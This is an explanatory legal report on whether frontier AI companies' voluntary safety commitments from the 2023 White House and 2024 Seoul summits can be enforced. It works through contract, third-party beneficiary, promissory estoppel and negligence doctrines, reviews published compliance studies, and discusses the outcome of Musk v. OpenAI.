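# Legal routes to enforcing frontier AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

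## What did the companies promise, and to whom?

A voluntary safety commitment is an AI company's public promise that no statute required when it was made. It concerns how the company will test, secure or report on its models, or when it will withhold one. Two sets of these commitments cover most of the leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined them over the next year. In May 2024 sixteen companies, seven of them from outside the United States, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

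Neither set of commitments names a body that would punish a breach. The White House commitments "lack any enforcement mechanism", according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), which the law firm WilmerHale published in the month of the announcement. But companies are also accountable for their public statements under contract, negligence and consumer protection law and, where they have investors, securities law. A court or regulator applying any of these laws would start from the exact wording of the promise and ask who made it and to whom.

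### The White House commitments

President Biden convened the first seven companies on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves that day's fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

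The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the July commitments. Under safety, the companies committed to red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. Under security, they committed to protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could use to run a copy) and to rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, under trust, are to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

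In the July version, any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means the frontier of July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is in scope. If the frontier moves with each release, a company that always trails the leader never has a model in scope.

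In September, the White House changed the test for which models the commitments cover. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares a new model with the company's own most advanced model, so even a company in second place is covered whenever it surpasses its previous best. The September version also requires red-teaming and information sharing to be consistent with privacy law and the company's contracts, and testers need to examine listed risks such as biological weapons only "where relevant" to the model. It is unclear whether the companies that made commitments in July adopted the new wording. *Moving AI governance forward*, on OpenAI's website, reproduces the list with the July scope. Anyone suing over a particular model would first have to establish which version the company had adopted.

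In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" take effect. Neither version sets an end date, indicates whether state or foreign rules would count, or appoints anyone to judge the overlap. If a company honestly intended in 2023 to keep the commitments, changing its mind later would not mean it had misstated its intention.

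The White House announced that it had "secured" the commitments, which suggests a promise to the government. But the document names no addressee and lists nothing that the government gave in return. The administration also described the commitments as only a first step toward binding obligations, which any company defending itself would quote. However, OpenAI republished the list on its own site, where customers and anyone else can read it. The fact sheets were also addressed to the public. They described the companies as testing "their AI systems before their release" and left out the full text's scope clause.

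### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set on 21 May 2024. By home country, as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* listed them, the original sixteen were:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
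- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu.ai

Nine of these had also made the White House commitments. The host government added more organizations in February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted four additions.

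The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers only frontier models and sets three outcomes. Companies are to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models; be accountable for developing and deploying them safely; and be suitably open about their approach with outsiders, including governments. Eight numbered paragraphs give the details. To show that they had achieved these outcomes, the companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025.

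In the framework, a company sets out thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it will keep risks below them, and describes what it will do if a model reaches one. The most demanding commitment in either set is in Paragraph IV, where the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below the thresholds. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough.

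The companies also allowed that their approaches "may evolve", and promised to explain any changes and their reasons in public updates. So a company may still comply with the text if it revises its framework openly, but not if it does so silently.

The Seoul text, like the White House one, names no addressee. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, described the promise as one made to the two governments and to "the public at large". The launch gives this advocate's reading some support. Senior officers of many of the companies supplied statements for the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Amazon's general counsel was "proud to endorse" the commitments and agreed that companies should be open about how they are honoring them. After that statement, Amazon could hardly argue that the governments had attributed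 the commitments to it without its agreement.

### Statements of fact, promises and aspirations

The clauses in these documents differ greatly in legal weight. Some state present facts, some make definite promises of future action, and others express aspirations.

| Clause | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The companies intend the commitments to last until similar regulation arrives | White House | Statement of fact, about a state of mind |
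| OpenAI does not deploy models past its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk | OpenAI's framework, quoted by METR | Statement of fact about a practice, and by implication a promise |
| Publish a report for each significant new public model in scope | White House | Definite promise |
| Publish a safety framework by the summit in France | Seoul | Definite promise |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Seoul | Definite promise, with a threshold of the company's choosing |
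| "Work toward" sharing information about risks | White House | Aspiration |
| "Commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children | White House | Aspiration |

A statement of present fact is true or false when the company makes it. If a developer writes that outside experts tested a model before release, and none did, the statement was false, and the law of misrepresentation and deception can apply directly. The statement must usually also be material, meaning likely to affect the decision of the consumer or investor who received it.

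Promises are harder to enforce than statements of fact. A promise concerns the future, so breaking it does not necessarily make it a false statement. Contract law enforces promises themselves, but generally only those made as part of a bargain in which each side gives something. Misrepresentation law can apply if the company never meant to keep its promise, because it then misrepresented its intentions. A promise may also imply a claim about the present. For example, a company that says it will stop at a threshold suggests that it has some way of telling when it gets there.

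Aspirations seldom support a legal claim. Courts tend to treat them as puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. A judge would have no standard for deciding whether a company has "generally" advanced privacy.

Few clauses in either set are pure statements of fact. Companies make those statements later, when they publish frameworks or reports on new models that describe what they do or have done. These later documents may well be more useful to a claimant than the original commitments. Many of the definite promises also leave important details undefined. The companies clearly promised to red-team every major public release in scope, but WilmerHale noted that they had not agreed on a common set of tests, a precise standard for watermarks, or the level of detail in their public reports.

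### Have the companies kept them?

The most thorough check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so the scores are now out of date. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

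Security of model weights came out worst, with an average of 17% and eleven companies on zero. (The results section of the paper has 22.9% instead. The lower figure is the one that fits the individual scores: eleven zeros, three companies on two thirds, and two on one third.)

A zero here means that the researchers found no public document sufficient to show that the company had kept the commitment. It does not prove a breach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies never promised to publish evidence of compliance, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company also has good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential attackers, so a developer with excellent security could score zero.

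The points that companies did earn do not prove compliance either. The average score for watermarking was 92%, in large part because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. For a lawyer, the most important result may be that the two initial scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. If two careful readers with a detailed rubric disagree on about a quarter of the questions, a company accused of a breach should easily find a reading under which it complied.

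The main Seoul deadline is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework on its website. In February 2025 The Midas Project reported that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. That is a strict test, since a company that missed one detail fails along with a company that did nothing. In late 2025, going by the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework. Of the other six, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published one. Those four are among the clearest cases of non-performance in this field, because the promise was definite and its deadline had passed months earlier.

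*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria measure good risk management, not compliance with the Seoul commitments, so a low score isn't evidence that a company broke its commitments. More important for enforcement, the paper found that the frameworks' wording often makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its word. Most of the companies qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

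The newest of these assessments, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was published in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic and C+ for OpenAI to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, which raises the separate question of what happens legally when a company changes its framework.

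These grades are expert opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the method penalizes developers who release their model weights openly.

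### The test promise and three questions

This report uses one example to compare the legal routes. Suppose a company announces that it will not develop a model past a stated threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research, unless specified safeguards are in place (the "test promise"). The company then trains such a model without the safeguards.

The test promise resembles real ones. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it examined in December 2025. Meta's was among the plainest: if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". OpenAI required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" threshold, whether or not it planned to release the model. But the test promise is clearer than most real ones, which often include the discretionary phrases that Stelling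 and colleagues describe, so a legal route that fails for the test promise will probably fail for the others.

The test promise is difficult for the law to handle because it concerns development. Nobody outside the company can see whether a model in training has passed a threshold, whereas a customer can see whether a company published a report. The model may also never go on sale.

The same three questions apply to each legal route, beginning with who may sue. A private plaintiff needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles someone in their position to a remedy. In US federal courts, the plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court order could redress. Public bodies, such as state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can often act without being injured themselves,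 but only within their legal powers.

The claimant must then prove each element of the cause of action, for example that the company made a statement, that the statement was misleading, and that it was material. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that each element is more likely true than not. For the test promise, much of the evidence would be in the company's internal evaluations. A private plaintiff normally gets such documents only through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material, and the complaint usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. Regulators can often demand documents before they sue.

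A court or agency may order damages, which compensate for a loss; an injunction, which requires a company to do something or stop doing it; or a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state. Regulators often settle for a consent order, which binds the company for years and carries penalties for violations. The choice of remedy matters a great deal for the test promise, because damages depend on a loss, and a company that has trained a model past its threshold but not yet released it may not have caused one.

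## Can anyone sue on the commitments in contract, reliance or negligence?

Of the possible claims on the test promise, breach of contract requires the least proof of wrongdoing. A company that breaks a contract is liable even if it meant to comply, and even if nobody was hurt. But the claimant has to show that a contract existed and that they can sue on it. Without a contract, someone who relied on the promise to their detriment may have a claim in promissory estoppel, and someone injured by the resulting model may have one in negligence.

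No court appears to have decided a contract, reliance or negligence claim based on the White House or Seoul commitments. The best guides are cases about other corporate promises and Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission.

### Did the companies contract with a government?

A US court would look for an agreement with reasonably definite terms and for consideration, meaning something each side gives in exchange for what the other gives. It would judge the parties' intentions by their outward conduct. Many of the rules appear in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Under section 21, the parties need not intend any legal consequences, but a clear sign that they intended none can prevent a contract from forming.

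The word "voluntary" is weaker evidence than it looks that the commitments were not meant to be legally binding, since people enter all contracts voluntarily. Better evidence is that the Biden administration called the White House commitments a first step toward binding obligations, which strongly suggests it did not think they were binding already.

English courts ask directly whether the parties intended to create legal relations. They presume so in business dealings, but the wording can still defeat the claim. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company had told a bank in a letter that its policy was to ensure that a subsidiary could meet its debts. The subsidiary collapsed and the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held that the letter was only a statement of the parent's policy at the time, not a promise about the future. Parts of the safety frameworks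 use the same present tense, such as OpenAI's statement about its "High" threshold. The testing promise is better for a claimant because it concerns what the company will do.

Under section 33 of the Restatement, terms are definite enough if a court can tell whether someone has broken them and what remedy to give. The test promise might meet that standard if the company had specified which evaluations show that a model can automate AI research. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is more doubtful, because it leaves so much to the company's judgment. Courts call a promise illusory, and refuse to enforce it, if it leaves the promisor free to do as it likes. A claimant could reply that the company's discretion narrowed once it published a threshold, and that parties to a contract must use their discretion in good faith. That argument is reasonable, but the duty of good faith only arises if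 there is a contract.

A contract claim would probably fail in the United States for lack of consideration. *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties* (Metzger and Phillips, 1988) explains that the promisor must have sought something in exchange for the promise, and the other side must have given it for that reason. It repeats an illustration from the Restatement in which A promises B a gift of $10 and B, counting on the money, agrees to buy a book. There is no consideration, even though B relied on the promise, because A did not make it to get B to buy a book.

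The governments gave the companies favorable publicity and a place at a summit, but nothing in the texts suggests that the companies made their promises in exchange for these. An understanding that the government would hold off on regulation would have been more valuable, but the White House text refers to future regulation, and three months after the first announcement President Biden signed an executive order with reporting requirements for the largest models. An American claimant would also have to show that the official who made any such deal had actual authority to bind the government.

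The Seoul commitments raise the same problem in English law, which also requires consideration for an ordinary contract. South Korea's civil-law system has no such requirement, so the lack of an exchange might be less of an obstacle in a Korean court. The court would still need to find an agreement that both sides meant to be binding. The Seoul text does not make the UK or South Korean government a party, or choose a governing law.

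The commitments do not look like a contract between the companies, although mutual promises can be consideration and a company that kept its word might well resent a rival that did not. Neither document makes one company's promise conditional on another's, and new companies joined both sets of commitments without any sign that the earlier ones had to accept them.

Even if a government had a contract, it would still have to choose to enforce it. It would have little financial loss to claim if a developer broke its promise to test, so it would probably ask for an injunction. Courts can grant one when money would be an inadequate remedy, but a judge would be reluctant to supervise the training of an AI model on the basis of a press release.

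### Could members of the public enforce a promise made to a government?

People outside a contract can sometimes sue on it. Section 302 of the Restatement separates intended beneficiaries, who can sue, from incidental ones, who would benefit if the parties perform but cannot sue. Someone may qualify as an intended beneficiary if the circumstances show that the party receiving the promise intended them to benefit from it, and letting them sue would fit the intentions of both parties.

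Section 313 sets a stricter rule for government contracts, because almost everything a government buys is supposed to benefit the public. A company that promises a government to do something for the public is not generally liable to individual members of the public for the consequences of failing to do it. There are exceptions if the contract provides for such liability, or if the government itself would be liable to the individual and a direct claim would fit the contract and the law behind it. Neither set of safety commitments comes close to either exception. The governments did want the promises to protect the public, and The Midas Project relies on much the same idea when it describes them as promises to the public, but under section 313 that purpose is not generally enough to let an individual sue.

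*Martinez v. Socoma Companies*, a 1974 California Supreme Court decision, shows how strict the rules on third-party contract claims can be. Companies had taken federal money in return for promising to create jobs for unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The residents sued when the jobs did not appear. They lost, even though they were a defined group, the promise was specific, and the government had paid for it. A member of the public suing an AI company would have none of those advantages.

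The best-known case about a corporate code of conduct is *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2009. According to LexPlug's *Doe v. Walmart Stores*, Wal-Mart developed its "Standards for Suppliers" in 1992 and included them in its contracts with foreign suppliers. Workers at the suppliers' factories argued that Wal-Mart had broken a promise to monitor working conditions, and that the promise was meant to protect them.

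The court found that Wal-Mart had made no promise to monitor, so it never had to decide whether the workers were intended beneficiaries of one. In its opinion, available on FindLaw, the court noted that Wal-Mart could cancel orders if a supplier broke the standards, but that the contracts set no comparable consequence if Wal-Mart failed to monitor. A beneficiary cannot have greater rights than the party who received the promise. The law firm Littler summarized the clause as allowing Wal-Mart to inspect but not requiring it to.

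*Doe* depended on a clause that reserved a right, so AI companies would overstate the case if they cited it as authority that voluntary codes are unenforceable. "We will not develop this model" is a promise about the company's own conduct, and a court could not reject it for the same reason. The larger problem for someone suing an AI company is that the companies probably had no contracts with the governments, whereas Wal-Mart had contracts with its suppliers.

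Under English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a contract term that benefits them if the contract identifies them by name or as part of a class, unless the parties did not intend the outsider to be able to enforce it. The Act also requires a valid contract, and "the public" would be an unusually large class.

### Are published policies part of the customer's contract?

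Customers, by contrast, already have a contract with the company, but they need to show that the published safety promise is one of the contract's terms. The closest analogy is a privacy policy. Both are public statements that the company alone writes about how it will behave, and few customers read them.

The early decisions favored companies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, despite a website policy on sharing personal data. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim in 2004. It held that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy before buying their tickets. In 2005, JetBlue passengers sued in a federal court in New York over a similar transfer to a defense contractor. The court was willing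 to accept at the dismissal stage that the passengers had relied on the policy, but it dismissed the claim because contract law does not give damages for a loss of privacy.

Some later courts, however, have let similar claims proceed. In *Svenson v. Google* (2015), a federal judge in California let a customer pursue a claim that she had paid for a service with more privacy than she got. In 2019 another judge in the same district let Facebook users pursue a contract claim that the company had shared their data with outside apps, including the one behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's terms of service had incorporated its data policy, and California law allows nominal damages for breach of contract without proof of financial loss.

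Scholars disagree about how far courts have moved towards treating privacy policies as contracts. Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who were drafting a new Restatement on consumer contracts, collected and coded the decisions they could find. They reported in *Searching for the Common Law* (2017) that courts had mostly treated privacy policies as contracts and were increasingly doing so. Gregory Klass re-examined the same cases in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law* (2019) and found little support for that trend.

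Much of this dispute is about what counts as a holding. Suppose that the parties do not contest whether a privacy policy is a contract, and the judge dismisses the case because the customer lost nothing. Someone counting outcomes could record this as a decision that treats the policy as a contract. Klass objects that the judge did not decide that question because the case never required it. The total therefore depends on judgments that readers cannot see from the number alone. His objection seems right, and it matters here because safety frameworks have even less case law behind them than privacy policies, so an AI customer could not safely tell a court that the question was settled.

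The company's terms of service could also hinder a customer's claim. Such terms often cap the company's liability, require arbitration and include a clause making them the entire agreement. If they do not refer to the safety framework, that clause is a strong argument that the framework is not part of the contract.

A customer may also struggle to prove a loss. A customer who pays for privacy and does not get it has received a worse service. But if the company secretly trains a dangerous new model, a customer using an old model gets the same service as before. The customer could claim to have paid extra for a responsible supplier, but it would be difficult to put a price on that, and nominal damages would not deter a large company.

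A business customer with bargaining power can avoid most of these problems by writing the safety promise into its own contract, along with rights to information and termination. Governments can do the same when they buy AI. This works because the customer has paid for a new promise and no longer relies on the public commitment.

### Who could say that they relied on the promise?

Promissory estoppel can enforce a promise without consideration. As Metzger and Phillips recount, American courts had been protecting people who relied on certain gratuitous promises, such as promises of pensions or gifts of land, well before the first Restatement set out a general rule in section 90 in 1932. They divide that rule into four elements:

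1. The defendant made a promise.
2. The defendant should reasonably have expected it to induce action or forbearance "of a definite and substantial character".
3. The promise did induce such action or forbearance.
4. Enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

The second Restatement, in 1981, dropped the requirement that the reliance be definite and substantial. It also extended the rule to reliance by third persons and allowed courts to limit the remedy as justice requires. This last change is important for safety promises because a court that finds for the claimant may limit the award to what the claimant lost by relying on the promise, instead of ordering the company to keep it.

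The test promise probably satisfies the first element. Many courts require a clear and definite promise, though Metzger and Phillips found that some had enforced promises too incomplete to be contractual offers. A framework under which the company "may consider" a pause would fail in most courts. A company would also point to the Seoul text's statement that its approach may evolve, and argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a policy it had reserved the right to change.

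The other elements depend on who is suing. Employees may have the best claim. Companies use their safety policies to recruit, and a researcher who left a secure job because of a specific promise has given something up in a way the company could have foreseen. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, for example, it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the team's work over four years. A researcher could plausibly say that they joined because of that promise and would otherwise have stayed in their old job.

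Some precedent protects employees in this position. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist resigned from one job after accepting another, and the new employer then withdrew the offer. The Minnesota Supreme Court let him recover what he had lost by quitting. Courts in many states have also enforced promises in employee handbooks, at least where the employer did not include a clear disclaimer. But those promises concerned the employee's own job. If an AI company trained a model it had promised not to train, an employee who still had a well-paid position there might struggle to show a loss. A researcher who resigned in protest would have a clearer loss.

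Donors can easily show reliance if they gave money because of a promise, and a nonprofit that solicits gifts should expect that reliance. But most frontier developers are businesses that do not depend on donations. Customers seldom read safety frameworks and would usually struggle to prove that one changed what they bought. Investors are more likely to read them, and their reliance can involve large sums, but a sophisticated investor normally has a written agreement in which it could have asked for the promise. Investors also have statutory claims that suit them better than promissory estoppel.

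A government might argue that it relied on the companies' commitments by refraining from regulating. This argument avoids the need to show consideration. It would probably fail on the fourth element of promissory estoppel, that injustice can be avoided only by enforcing the promise, because the government could legislate instead. In the UK, the government would also face the rule that promissory estoppel is generally available in English law only as a defense, not as a claim.

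To show reliance, members of the public would have to point to something they did, or decided not to do, because of the promise. Merely feeling safer is not enough. Metzger and Phillips supported some protection for third parties but argued for limits, because promissory liability to everyone who hears of a promise could become very broad. A statement a company publishes to the whole world is close to the extreme case they had in mind.

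### Musk v. OpenAI

The main recent test of promises about an AI company's mission was a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and donated about $38 million to it. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in California, alleging that they had promised to keep OpenAI an open-source nonprofit and then turned it into a business. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was also a defendant.

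The alleged promises concerned corporate structure, not safety testing. But they resemble the safety commitments in that the founders made them without a formal contract and later had strong commercial reasons to abandon them. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk had invested a great deal of money "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). The next month she denied a preliminary injunction. According to Courthouse News, she found no contract or gift document beyond a series of emails, and called the merits a "toss-up".

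The claims then met different fates:

| Claim | Ruling in May 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Dismissed | |
| Implied contract, from conduct | Allowed to proceed | Musk gave it up in October 2025 in favor of unjust enrichment |
| False advertising under California law | Dismissed | |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Allowed to proceed | Survived summary judgment in January 2026; Musk dropped both in April |
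| Breach of charitable trust | Allowed to proceed | Went to trial; too late |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed to proceed | Went to trial; too late |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) gives the reasons for the early rulings. The judge rejected the argument that emails between 2015 and 2019 formed an express contract, but she accepted that the parties' conduct might have created an implied one. She also held that the alleged promises about nonprofit status were specific enough not to be puffery. This helps anyone suing on a definite safety promise, though she was ruling on Musk's allegations and did not decide whether they were true.

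The false advertising claim shows why a public statement is harder to sue on than a private assurance. Musk based the claim on a statement OpenAI published in December 2015. But according to the complaint, he had already agreed to provide funding that June, and the exhibits showed that he had helped write the statement. The judge found nothing to suggest that he had relied on OpenAI's public statements to his detriment. Most people suing over the White House commitments would not have helped draft them, but they would still need to show that they lost money or property because of what they read.

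In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case before trial, and her reasoning is especially useful to donors (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). State attorneys general traditionally enforce charitable trusts, which arise when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that donors could not enforce them, and that Musk had in any case given up his interest by donating through intermediaries. The judge rejected both arguments and held that a donor who creates a charitable trust has standing to enforce it. She also found a real dispute over whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

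By the same logic, someone who gave money to a nonprofit AI developer on condition that it stop at a capability threshold might be able to enforce that condition. A gift for the organization's general purposes would not be enough. This route also would not work against a developer that had never been a charity.

The fraud ruling applies more widely, because an insincere promise can be a misrepresentation whether or not a charity made it. The evidence here was unusually direct. Brockman wrote in his private files in November 2017 that "it was a lie" to claim commitment to the nonprofit if they became a for-profit "three months later". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as showing an intention to deceive, although it could also have read them differently. Musk obtained the notes only through discovery, and a claimant who suspected that a company had never intended to keep the test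 promise would need similar records.

Reliance was disputed too. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", yet he continued to fund OpenAI until September 2020. OpenAI argued that he could not have relied on assurances he did not believe. Musk answered that Altman and Brockman had repeatedly reassured him. The judge left the question for trial, but it was never decided because Musk asked to drop the fraud claims about a week before the trial. Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that the judge granted the request on April 24.

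After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk.

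*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal later that month. A second phase of the case, including antitrust claims, remained possible.

The case therefore does not establish whether mission promises are enforceable. The judge thought several theories strong enough for trial, but those preliminary rulings took disputed facts in Musk's favor, and a trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts. The court also did not rule on promissory estoppel.

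The time limit is the part of the case that carries over best to safety commitments. The January order applied a two-year limit to unjust enrichment and a three-year limit to fraud, both running from when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the relevant facts. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not see the full extent of the change until 2023. AI companies may also weaken their safety practices gradually. A claimant who sues at the first sign of change may have too little evidence to proceed, but waiting for unmistakable proof risks missing the deadline.

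Cost may also limit who can sue. Even Musk, who is the richest person in the world and was present when the promises were made, did not get a decision on the merits. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, cites the case as evidence that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance.

### Can a broken promise prove negligence?

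A claimant in negligence must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them harm. They don't need a contract or, in most cases, to have relied on a promise. A safety commitment is mainly relevant to whether the company took reasonable care, because it can help a court decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

Suppose a company trains a model past its threshold without the promised safeguards, and someone steals the weights and uses the model in an attack that injures people. The company's framework would be evidence that it had foreseen the risk and knew of a feasible precaution. If its competitors had all adopted the precaution, that would be evidence of an industry custom, and departing from a custom tends to suggest negligence. None of this evidence is conclusive, and the company could argue that the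 precaution was excessive or that another measure worked equally well.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for this route, arguing that voluntary AI standards, including the risk management framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have legal force through tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Its main legal example is a 1932 decision about tugboats that lacked working radio receivers. The court found the owners at fault even though they had followed common practice, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that a weather warning could have saved.

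The tugboat case supports an important part of the argument, that a developer cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. But it does not establish that a published standard binds everyone in the industry, or even the companies that endorsed it. The case concerns what counts as reasonable care, and the tugboat owners plainly owed some duty to the people whose cargo they were towing. Whether an AI developer owes a duty to everyone its model might eventually hurt is a separate and harder question. Kierans and colleagues argue for "expanded duties of care" for frontier models, which suggests they do not think existing law clearly goes far enough. It would be safer to describe the commitments as "evidence that a court may consider" than as having "legal force".

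The common reply is that using promises this way punishes the companies that make them. A developer that promises six precautions and takes five could look worse in court than one that promised nothing and took two. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), in which a customer had slipped on a wet floor, the Indiana Supreme Court held that a store's own manual does not set the legal standard of care, though it can still be evidence. The court reasoned that a company may choose to do more than the law requires and should not be discouraged from following best practices. For a similar reason, federal courts generally don't let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover promises made beforehand.

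Kierans and colleagues expect the incentives to run the other way. They cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry which found that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's exposure to liability. Both effects could be real, because documented commitments help a company that keeps them and hurt one that doesn't. Many companies may respond by making vaguer promises, which bring some of the reputational benefit with less of the legal risk. The discretionary phrases that Stelling and colleagues found throughout the safety frameworks are at least consistent with this, although companies also have technical reasons to want flexibility.

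A promise can sometimes help to establish the duty itself. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who undertakes to provide a service to another, and should recognize that it is necessary to protect a third person, can be liable to that third person for physical harm caused by doing it carelessly. The claimant must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty the recipient of the service owed the claimant, or that someone relied on the undertaking. The Ninth Circuit found no such duty in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, where the company had only reserved the right to inspect.

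This doctrine adds less to a promise not to train a model, because a company already has a general duty to take reasonable care when its own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. It adds more when a company offers to protect people from risks that others create. For example, a developer might promise a government to watch for and report attempts to build biological weapons with its model. If the government scaled back its own monitoring as a result, and the developer then carelessly ignored an obvious warning, the victims of an attack would have a plausible argument under section 324A. The argument would be more doubtful if the company had never begun to carry out its promise, because the second Restatement left open whether a bare promise counts as an undertaking.

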